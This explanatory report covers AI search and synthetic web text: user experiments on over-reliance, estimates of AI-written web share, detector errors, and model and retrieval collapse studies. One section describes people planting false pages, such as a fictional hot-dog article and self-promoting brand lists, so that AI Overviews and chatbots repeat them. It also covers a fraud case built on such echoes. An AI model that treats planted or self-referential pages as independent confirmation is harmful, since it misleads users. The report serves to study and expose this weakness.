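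The researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided, so the experiment measures what a one-sided summary can do. Google's Overviews often aren't one-sided, though some do take a stance on sensitive questions. Participants also couldn't click the results or choose their own query. They answered the survey immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

### Faster decisions and uncaught errors

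Direct comparisons with a search engine show why people like generated answers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and choose a car from each of five pairs. The better car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine or a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The last pair included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong.

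| Average result | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the choice the model tended to get wrong | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the routine choices, people with the language model took half as long as the other group and were about as accurate. On the last choice, 24 of the 51 people with the language model (47%) chose correctly, all of whom had received correct information. The other 27 received wrong information and chose wrongly, so nobody caught the error. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again, although it gave a large car a suspiciously small cargo space. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

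The tool's answer depended on how people asked. Many of the people who answered incorrectly had pasted the whole task into a single query, and the model gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. The 11 people who made four or more queries all got correct information, probably because they asked for one measurement at a time.

Companies have replaced GPT-3.5, and this tool had no web search, links or follow-up questions, so the result is weak evidence of how often current products are wrong. It is better evidence of how people react to an error that looks like a normal answer. In a later experiment, Yazan and colleagues found over-reliance even when people could use the whole web.

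Other experiments that Yazan and colleagues review show a similar trade-off. People were more satisfied and felt more successful with Microsoft's Bing chatbot than with its ordinary search, but they performed no better across 24 tasks. People who checked claims with a chatbot's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong. On medical questions, people who could use both AI and web search were less accurate than people without AI access.

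Chatbots may help some people more than they help the average user in these studies. Some people struggle to think of good keywords, like those with low health literacy in the clinical-trial experiment, who did better with a conversational agent. A chatbot can also answer in Vietnamese from pages written in English, which may be the only practical way for some people to use those pages. None of the experiments above measured the benefit of getting answers from pages in another language.

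### What people learn

People can get a correct answer without learning much about the subject. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of them, participants used either a chatbot or ordinary search to research a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend.

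*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a series of experiments, the first of which compared ChatGPT with Google among 1,104 people. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time on the topic, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into the advice they wrote. Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries wrote shorter and more similar advice. Readers, who didn't know which tool the writer had used, found this advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

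Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary, and those who read the summary gave shallower advice. In another experiment everyone used Google, and those who saw an AI Overview gave shallower advice than those who saw ordinary results. So neither the brand nor any greater variety in the information Google showed people explains the whole difference.

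People who used a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links still came away with shallower knowledge than people who used Google, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. About 800 people took part in the experiment, and only about one in four opened any of the links. Melumad wrote on ScienceAlert that people weren't motivated to dig deeper once they had a summary.

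"Shallower knowledge" is a strong description of these results. The researchers judged depth from what people reported and from the advice they wrote, but someone who knows a lot about gardening may not feel like writing much. Participants also earned the same amount regardless of the quality of their advice. People who used summaries also spent less time, so they may have learned as much per minute. A test of what people remembered a week later would be more convincing.

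A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google. The students who used ChatGPT put in less mental effort, but their inquiry had less depth.

Research on education is more favourable to language models. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025, which tended to find moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge among students who used language models. These studies cover many ways of teaching with a model, including some that make students do more work, and most don't compare models with search engines. They show that a language model doesn't have to make learning shallow, but not that reading a summary is as good as reading sources.

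Chatbots don't necessarily narrow what people read. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied people's natural browsing and found that language-model use was associated with greater individual exploration of the web. Chatbots may not be the cause, since curious people may be more likely to use them.

### Which effort is worth keeping?

Shah and Bender argue that some friction helps people understand and question what they find. The experiments support this for some tasks, but they also show that much of the effort in ordinary search is wasted. People with a search engine spent nearly two minutes longer on each routine car choice and were no more accurate.

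A rough calculation shows when that time is worth spending. Suppose people save 1.8 minutes per question by using a language model, never catch its errors, and would have found the right answer by searching. If a share e of its answers is wrong, then:

time saved per extra mistake = 1.8 minutes / e

People save 18 minutes for each extra mistake they make if one answer in ten is wrong, and three hours if one in a hundred is. Either saving might be worth a mistake about which film to watch, but not one about how much alcohol is safe with a painkiller. Better models make this trade-off more attractive for everyday questions, though people may then check even less.

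Checking usually catches errors when it is specific. Asking for one measurement at a time helped in the car experiment, and asking whether a surprising number is right might help too. Opening several more pages at random is less useful, especially for someone who can't judge their quality. A low-stakes lookup may not be worth checking.

Learning depends on a different kind of effort: comparing sources and working out how they fit together. Someone who plans to grow vegetables for years will probably benefit from that effort, while someone who only needs to know when to plant tomatoes won't. Melumad makes a similar distinction and recommends language models for quick facts. People can also combine language models with search engines. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes students using AI to clarify a problem and suggest keywords, then a search engine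 to confirm facts and revise the answer.

### Interface changes that helped

The best-tested way to show people where to check is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a tool based on GPT-3 and randomly chose how it displayed measurements. One group saw plain text. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the more probable numbers in green.

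On the choice where the model's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. The marks worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people in the two coloured groups whose first query covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question on this choice, up from 5 of 24 on the previous one. In the plain-text group, 2 of 19 did so on each choice. Accuracy on the easier choices stayed high, and people's ratings of the tool didn't fall significantly.

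More than four in ten people still chose wrongly, and the researchers had made the warnings unusually reliable. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first about the difficult choice, so errors and red marks tended to coincide. In a real product, a model that copies an old phone number from an outdated page may assign it a high probability, so the number would appear in green.

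This also helps explain why highlighting looked less useful in Li and Aral's experiment. They measured general trust in an answer, which fell, along with clicks and time spent. Lower trust is an improvement only if people lose trust mainly in the claims that are wrong. Developers would need to test whether their warnings help people catch errors, since a warning on every answer could teach people to ignore warnings.

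Other changes had more limited effects:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot instead of a warm one | Less agreement with wrong answers, in the test by Yazan and colleagues |
| Reference links | More clicks and more time spent, but also more trust in answers with invalid links, according to Li and Aral |
| AI summary in the middle of the page instead of at the top | A weaker effect on attitudes, but no clear change in intentions or policy support, according to Xu, Dash and colleagues |
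| Links added to ChatGPT's summaries | Still shallower learning than with Google, according to Melumad and Yun |

Search engines can reduce wasted effort without writing an answer. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* describes a study in which graduate students and postdoctoral researchers could narrow their results by choosing from a set of keywords. They found more of the relevant material, and a wider variety of it, than with an ordinary text search, with no increase in the share of irrelevant results. They didn't have to guess what to type next, but they still had to read and compare the sources themselves.

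## Is generated text polluting the web?

Synthetic text can mislead people who never use a chatbot, because much of it ends up on web pages that turn up in searches. Shah and Bender call this *pollution*, because synthetic material spreads and makes trustworthy sources harder to find or recognise. The most careful estimate so far is that about a quarter of the pages a crawler can reach contain text that a language model wrote or edited. The extent of the harm is less clear, because the researchers who count synthetic pages don't check whether the pages are accurate.

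### The web as an ecosystem

*Envisioning Information Access Systems* treats the web as an *information ecosystem*, in which readers, authors, sites and search tools rely on one another. Much of it depends on trust, since readers want to find reliable sources and authors want to show that they are reliable. Provenance saves time for both. For example, a reader who knows that a page comes from a careful hospital doesn't have to check every sentence. Shah and Bender argue that synthetic text makes such sources harder to find, and that readers may eventually stop trusting good sources even when they find them.

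Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had posted thousands of its answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Many were wrong but looked good, and often only an expert who read them closely could tell. The volunteers who maintained the site's quality couldn't keep up, so Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers. The company later reversed the ban, its volunteer moderators went on strike, and negotiations restored a fairly strict policy.

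Shah and Bender also argue that synthetic material spreads from one part of the web to others, the way a toxic spill in a river reaches the estuary. In August 2023 Bender saw a picture of a baby peacock on Facebook, in a group named NATIONAL GEOGRAPHIC that had no connection with the magazine. She shared it, then took it down after two friends told her it was fake. The next day she searched Google to find out what baby peacocks really look like. The fake picture and others like it were prominent in the results, so anyone who used Google to check the picture might have concluded that it was real.

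That same month the author Jane Friedman reported that someone had uploaded books, probably written with AI, to Amazon under her name. The books then appeared on her profile on Goodreads, a book review site. She got this corrected, probably because she has a large following, but she pointed out that authors can't reasonably be expected to keep watching for such things.

The third case involved no AI at first. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written or edited almost half of the Scots-language Wikipedia. Developers often train language software on Wikipedia, so a program that learned Scots from those pages would probably produce more bad Scots. (Whether models get worse when they learn from other models' text is a separate question.)

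### Where the metaphor misleads

Generated text isn't inherently harmful the way a toxic chemical is. A hair salon that has a model translate its opening hours correctly hasn't polluted anything, while the Scots articles were harmful although a person wrote them. Spam, fake reviews and pages written only to rank well in search are also much older than language models. The word "spill" also suggests an accident, but many releases are deliberate. The technology site CNET, for example, began publishing articles by a language model in November 2022 under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Nobody outside CNET noticed until January, and the articles contained numerous errors although human editors had supposedly checked them.

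The pollution metaphor works better as a description of who has to deal with generated text. A plausible answer takes almost no effort to generate, but someone who knows the subject has to check it, and that person is often an unpaid volunteer. Shah and Bender quote a programmer who compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with so many requests that it can't serve its real visitors. On that view, synthetic text could do harm even if most of it were true, because readers would have more to sort through.

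Generated text also makes it harder to tell whether a real organisation is behind a website. A site with staff biographies, job adverts and a diversity policy used to take days of work, so it was weak evidence that the organisation was real, but anyone can now generate one in minutes.

### How much of the web is synthetic?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the most careful estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages dating from January 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web that AI developers use for training. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

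Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) examined 490,000 pages from the same archive, all in English. It found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of the pages from July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

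The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that counts new articles and lists rather than all pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that the share written mainly by AI has stayed near 50% for five quarters. An earlier round covered 65,000 web addresses. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if its detector classified half or less of the text as human-written, according to *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*.

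| Who counted | What they counted | Share synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

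The share of synthetic pages depends on whether you count new pages or all pages, because old pages stay online. Suppose the web starts with 1,000 human-written pages and gains 100 a year, half of them synthetic. After one year, 50 of 1,100 pages are synthetic, or 4.5%. After five years, 250 of 1,500 are synthetic, or 17%, even though the synthetic share of new pages stayed at 50%.

In that example, the overall share rises more slowly each year, whereas Visokay and colleagues found it rising faster. Synthetic text may still be becoming more common on pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as shop listings, or people may be using models to rewrite old pages. Graphite suspects that its figure levelled off because publishers found that AI-written articles do badly in search.

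### What detectors get wrong

All these estimates rely on detectors, programs that look for patterns of wording that are common in models' writing. People sometimes write that way too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages are synthetic, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- Synthetic pages flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- Human-written pages flagged: 2% of 900 = 18

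The detector flags 113 of the 1,000 pages, but people wrote 18 of those. Its estimate that 11.3% of the pages are synthetic is fairly good, since the true figure is 10%. It is much less reliable for judging a single page, because about one in six flagged pages is a false positive. That share rises as synthetic text becomes rarer. If only 1% of the pages were synthetic, people would have written about two thirds of the flagged ones.

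Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct the count. If *s* is the share of synthetic pages it catches and *f* is the share of human pages it wrongly flags, then:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.113 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.10

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction. Almost no web pages were synthetic before 2022, so they estimate the false alarm rate from how often the detectors flag older pages. They estimate the miss rate from text of known origin. They let both rates vary with language, and the false alarm rate also vary with length and type of site. One of their two detectors, Binoculars, caught only 15% of synthetic text in languages other than English, so they used it only on English.

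Pew Research Center didn't correct its figures in this way. Its detector flagged 0.57% of pages on .edu sites, which mostly belong to American universities, in the first half of 2021 and 1.03% in the first half of 2026. If the false-alarm rate hasn't changed, people wrote more than half of the .edu pages flagged in 2026, compared with about 12% of the flagged .com pages. The .edu figure is very rough because it rests on only about 16 flagged pages.

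Pew also compared its detector, Open Pangram, with a commercial model from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two detectors that call nearly everything human will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pew's kappa was 0.61, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages.

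Detector error explains only a small part of the gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English pages, even though both used Open Pangram. If the detector missed 31% of synthetic pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, correcting for those errors would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus and other boilerplate. Pew used all the text on each page, which could have diluted the signs of AI. For now, the true share of English pages that are AI-generated is uncertain by a factor of about three.

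The two groups agree much better about where synthetic text is common:

| Type of site | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. Synthetic text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least connected. The two lowest of their six groups, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder, accounted for almost four fifths of the increase in synthetic text since 2021. People mostly read well-connected sites, so the synthetic share of what they read is probably below a quarter. But an obscure page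 may be the only one that answers an unusual question.

Detectors are still unsafe to use on a single text, because a false-alarm rate that hardly affects a survey of the web can seriously damage one person's reputation. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

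### Synthetic pages among the citations

Search systems can show synthetic pages to people who would never otherwise have come across them. In *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, Memon and West (2024) warned that generated answers would eventually be based on generated pages. They pointed out that Google was already indexing text by Poe, the chatbot of the question-and-answer site Quora.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often chatbots cite AI-generated pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 712 questions, all of which real people had asked, about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram's commercial detector judged 3,056 of those, or 16%, to be AI-generated.

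| System | Synthetic pages cited | Share of its sources | Synthetic pages per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,614 | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 782 | 14.7% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 472 | 9.4% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 765 | 7.3% | 1.1 |

ChatGPT has the lowest share of synthetic pages but cited about as many per question as Gemini, because it cited twice as many pages overall. Its 7.3% share is also too low, because the total includes pages the researchers couldn't read. If they had been able to read as large a fraction of ChatGPT's sources as they could on average, the share would be about 10%.

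The overall figure of 16% is more likely to be too low than too high. The detector flagged none of 200 texts that people had written before ChatGPT, though its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Even at that rate, only about 240 of the 3,056 flagged pages would be false alarms. The detector also missed 33 of the 105 articles that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested from sites journalists had identified as AI-written.

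The audit can't show whether search systems favour synthetic pages or avoid them, because it didn't include ordinary search results for the same questions. Its 16% is half the share that Visokay and colleagues found among English pages, which would suggest that the systems filter out many synthetic pages. But it is also well above Pew's 10%, which would suggest that they favour them.

The audit also didn't test whether the flagged pages were accurate. Some were medical papers in an archive run by the US government, whose authors may have used a model only to improve their English. Others came from the *Times of India*, and 28 came from a site that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool". Nearly all the flagged pages (97%) were outside the 25 most cited sites, and most affected sites had just one such page, so a company couldn't solve the problem by blocking a few publishers. Readers can't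 easily avoid these pages either. The researchers checked 200 of them and found none that said AI had helped to write the page.

### An oil company with a fictional website

In July 2026 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that a synthetic website had nearly misled one of its reporters. He and his colleagues had spent weeks investigating the head of an oil refinery start-up in Texas, who seemed to be struggling to fund a single project. Shortly before publication they looked up another company he had registered, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website described a business with more than 850 employees and room for 28 million barrels of oil at six sites around the world.

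The reporter wondered whether the team had missed a major company. When he searched Google, an AI Overview described the business as real. The website also claimed the company had won an award, and when he searched for the award, an Overview named the company among its "recent notable recipients".

The reporters then found no trace of the executives outside the website, and the links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead. The Texas phone numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office, and nobody answered the foreign numbers. The site's code still contained a placeholder message with instructions to request a feature "in your next prompt". The registration led to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

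The company is legally registered, but everything on the website appears to be invented. Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it. A lawyer for the refinery start-up said it had no connection with the site. Nobody has established who made the site or why. Google replied that good pages may not exist for such uncommon searches, and that it uses examples like this one to improve its systems.

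The reporter appeared to have two sources, the website and the Overview, when he really had one. The rule for updating on evidence makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(Overview says so | true) / P(Overview says so | false)

If the Overview would repeat the website's claims whether or not they were true, finding them there doesn't change the odds that they are true. A second source helps only if it could have contradicted the first. Calling the phone numbers was a real test because the calls could have contradicted the website, whereas searching the company's name again could only have repeated it.

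### A false football career

In August 2026, prosecutors in Oregon charged Daejon Love and an alleged accomplice with fraud. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026) alleges that Love met women through dating apps, often posed as a San Francisco 49ers player, and persuaded them to put money into investments that didn't exist. It reports 26 victims and losses of about $1.3 million. Both men are presumed innocent.

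Love began his false career by posting as an injured receiver on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. The court document she quotes says that some women became suspicious and looked him up online. Because of his posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". *The San Francisco 49ers NFL Player Hoax* (2026) reports that some results still repeated the claim when investigators searched his name in January.

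Love also allegedly used the mistake as evidence. REVOLT, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, describes an Instagram story in which he said, "That's not me, that's Google," and showed an AI Overview that repeated his claim to be a San Francisco receiver.

In TMZ's *Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast* (2026), one woman said that a simple check of the team's roster exposed him. A person reading the roster can notice that a name is missing, but a system that looks for pages matching the name is more likely to find pages that make the claim, because hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a particular stranger does not play for the 49ers. That is probably why the Overview got such an easily checked fact wrong.

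Google isn't to blame for the whole fraud. Prosecutors date the scheme to February 2022, more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews, and they don't mention AI in their press release. They describe romantic relationships, displays of wealth, and apps that showed invented bank balances. Nobody has established how many of the women saw a false search answer, or whether any of them would otherwise have kept their money. The original false posts weren't necessarily synthetic. A person polluted the web with them, and the search system then generated synthetic text from them.

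### Planting false content on purpose

Some people publish false claims in the hope that search systems will repeat them. A BBC reporter tested this with a fictional article that named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. ProPublica notes that Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated the claim. The motive is usually commercial. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that publish AI-written "best of" lists and put themselves first.

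The hot-dog test shows that planting false claims can work on a subject nobody else has written about. The effect of planting on answers to ordinary questions is much less certain. Chatbots often repeated false claims about the news in NewsGuard's 2025 test, but planting isn't the only possible cause. A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood that spread without any campaign, or misread an accurate page.

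Other evidence suggests that planted pages have limited reach. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cited more reliable sites than the full page of ordinary results did. In the Australian test, most Overviews rejected the conspiracy theories. If Graphite is right that mass-produced articles rank badly, a system that relies on ordinary ranking will seldom retrieve them for popular questions.

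These results are compatible if planting false information works mainly in what researchers call data voids, subjects with few reliable pages. The oil company, the football player and the hot-dog contest are all such subjects. A false page about an obscure person or firm may have no good pages to compete with, unlike one that answers a common question. Search companies could withhold the generated answer when every source leads back to the person or company it is about, or say that the claim comes only from them.

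## Do generated answers get worse when they draw on generated text?

Synthetic text can affect generated answers through training, when developers train a new model on text that older models wrote, or through retrieval, when a search system bases its answer on such text. In experiments, models trained only on synthetic text get worse with each generation, but adding synthetic text to human text does much less harm. Retrieval is the more immediate concern for search because it needs no retraining, so a page published today could affect an answer tomorrow. So far, the evidence that retrieving synthetic text makes answers less varied comes from simulations.

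### Models that learn from other models

*Model collapse* happens when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and gradually loses touch with the original data. A die shows the basic mechanism. In ten rolls of a fair die, the chance that a given face, such as the 2, never comes up is:

(5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

If a fair die is rolled ten times, the chance that at least one of its six faces never comes up is about 73%. Suppose someone then makes a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls. If there was no 2, the new die can never land on 2, and neither can any later die made from its rolls. More faces will disappear in later rounds and none can come back, so eventually the die lands on the same face every time.

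*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in language models. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data. A fact that appears once per sample on average has about a 37% chance of being absent from a given sample. Models answering from memory already struggle with rare facts, such as a birthday that only one web page mentions.

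Unlike a die, a language model may also be too small to represent everything in its training data, or its training method may fit the data badly. Either problem can add false material as well as remove true material.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that, and so on. In one example, they gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The original model wrote about church architecture, with mistakes, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

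### Adding synthetic text instead of replacing human text

The die loses its faces because each new die depends only on the latest rolls, but old web pages mostly stay online, and AI companies keep copies of what they have already collected. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two situations by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the existing ones.

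They also proved a version of this result for a simple statistical model that fits a line to data. If *c* is the error that one round of fitting adds, the total after *n* rounds is:

- *c* × *n* if each round's data replace the old data
- at most *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if the data accumulate

After ten rounds the totals are 10*c* and about 1.5*c*. The second total never exceeds about 1.64*c*, because its terms shrink as each new batch becomes a smaller fraction of the data. In round ten the new batch is a tenth of the data, so its errors move the fitted line a tenth as far. The error is squared, so that round adds *c*/100.

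The experiments were small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In a similar test with pictures of faces, later models seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories even when data accumulated, though they still varied features such as gender.

Some theorists think that even a little synthetic text is harmful. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that the problem persists when the synthetic fraction is small, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1% can halt progress. That result means that as the amount of data grows without limit, extra data eventually stops helping. This is much less dramatic than a model writing about jackrabbits when asked about churches.

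People use "model collapse" for both outcomes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. For example, two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which errors doubled and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the errors had increased, and the other said it was not collapse because the increase had stopped.

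Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how long total collapse would take. In a model like the die, the expected number of generations is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the variety in the original data. With only ten rolls, the model collapses quickly, but the web has so much text that developers could train trillions of models before noticing. Rare content would disappear much sooner. They expect some of it to be lost but don't know how much or how fast.

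Synthetic text can improve a model. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a third of the training text was web pages rephrased by another model and the rest was ordinary web text, models reached the same level of error five to ten times faster than with ordinary web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Models trained only on textbook-style material that another model had written from scratch did notably worse. Each model was trained only once, so the experiment can't show what would happen after ten generations.

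The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard remedy of keeping human text in the training data. So far this seems to be enough to prevent a drastic decline. Models have become much better at answering factual questions from memory even as the synthetic share of the web has risen to perhaps a quarter. They could still have become worse on obscure subjects that few benchmarks cover.

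### Synthetic pages in the search results

A search system that uses RAG may write its answer from only ten pages, so a few synthetic ones can make up much of its evidence. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the Korean search company Naver, simulated this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then told a small model, GPT-5-nano, to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation and write 20 more pages per question by combining the originals. They added these to the originals one at a time, until two thirds of the pages were synthetic.

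Yu and colleagues ranked the pages separately with BM25, a standard formula that scores matching keywords, and with a language model. A language model then wrote an answer from the top ten pages.

| Synthetic share of the pool | Share of the top ten, by keywords | Share of the top ten, by language model | Correct answers, by keywords | Correct answers, by language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
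| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

When a third of the pool was synthetic, it held only five synthetic pages per question, and on average more than four of them reached the top ten. By the end, synthetic pages made up at least 80% of the results under both rankings and more than 80% of the sources cited in the answers, but the answers were about as accurate as before.

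Accuracy held up partly because the synthetic pages were more often correct than the originals. A model judged 67% of the synthetic pages correct, compared with 52% of the originals. GPT-5-nano had been able to combine several human-written pages, so it might have left out a mistake in one page if the others disagreed. In this test, a search engine that avoided synthetic pages would often have shown people less accurate ones.

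### Why steady accuracy can be misleading

Pages that draw on the same sources tend to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose five pages each have a 70% chance of being right. If people wrote them independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is 30%. A reader who sees five pages agree has strong evidence in the first case and only one page's worth in the second. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases, because a copied page counts as correct whenever the original is.

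Copies also cause problems when facts change. If five synthetic pages repeat an outdated directory entry like the one for Dr. Moss, they can push the clinic's newer notice out of the top ten results. A test that uses old questions with fixed answers won't detect this.

An earlier simulation, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), shows how errors can become permanent. In each of ten rounds, five language models used retrieved pages to answer factual questions from four standard collections, and their answers were added to the pool. Human-written text fell below 10% of the top 50 results. That figure partly reflects the design, since the models added about 50 texts per question, enough to fill the top 50 on their own.

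The proportion of correct answers barely changed, but the source pages did. At first, when the model got a question wrong, some of the top five pages often still contained the right answer. By the tenth round almost none did, and pages with the model's wrong answers had replaced them. A person who opened the sources to check a wrong answer would then have found pages that agreed with it. When the model was right, nearly all the top pages were right too. After the first few rounds, the model's answer to a question rarely switched between right and wrong.

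Ranking software may also favour synthetic text for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes work by Dai and co-authors, who found that systems that compare texts as vectors rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. One theory is that these systems treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes the bias to training, in which the systems learn a shortcut from superficial features of the relevant examples, and that shortcut happens to favour model-written text. Keyword-based systems show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

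### Pages written to mislead

Yu and colleagues ran a separate test with deliberately bad pages. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. The judge still rated 38% of these pages correct.

These pages did far worse in the rankings. When they made up two thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places under keyword ranking, down from 24% when they were half the pool. When the language model did the ranking, they took less than 0.1% of those places. Even with keyword ranking, at most 0.5% of citations in the answers went to misleading pages. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with keyword ranking and from 68.4% to 67.9% with the language model, but with 1,000 questions, either drop could be due to chance.

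Yu and colleagues call keyword ranking critically vulnerable, which seems too strong, since choosing pages at random would have given misleading pages about 67% of the places. They are right that ranking every page with a language model takes a lot of computation at the scale of a web search engine. The test can't show whether the systems detected falsehoods or just preferred better-optimised pages, because the helpful synthetic pages contained keywords from the original results and the misleading ones didn't draw on those results at all. A fraudster's copy of a good page with one phone number changed might rank much higher.

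### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith (August 2026) reported a more extreme result in *RAG Collapse*. When models retrieved articles based on their own earlier answers, their answers became more and more alike.

One of their questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a site where people broadcast live video, often of themselves playing games.) They gave GPT-5.2 a set of real web pages and asked it the question ten times. Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. They then had the model expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the web pages with it, and asked again. After four replacements, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was now in all of them, and Ninja, who had appeared often at first, was in none.

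The outcome depended partly on luck, as with the die. When Druck and Smith ran the simulation nine times, different streamers survived each time. Being popular at the start helped but didn't guarantee survival. Across their experiments, about 7–10% of the names that appeared in every answer at first were gone by the end.

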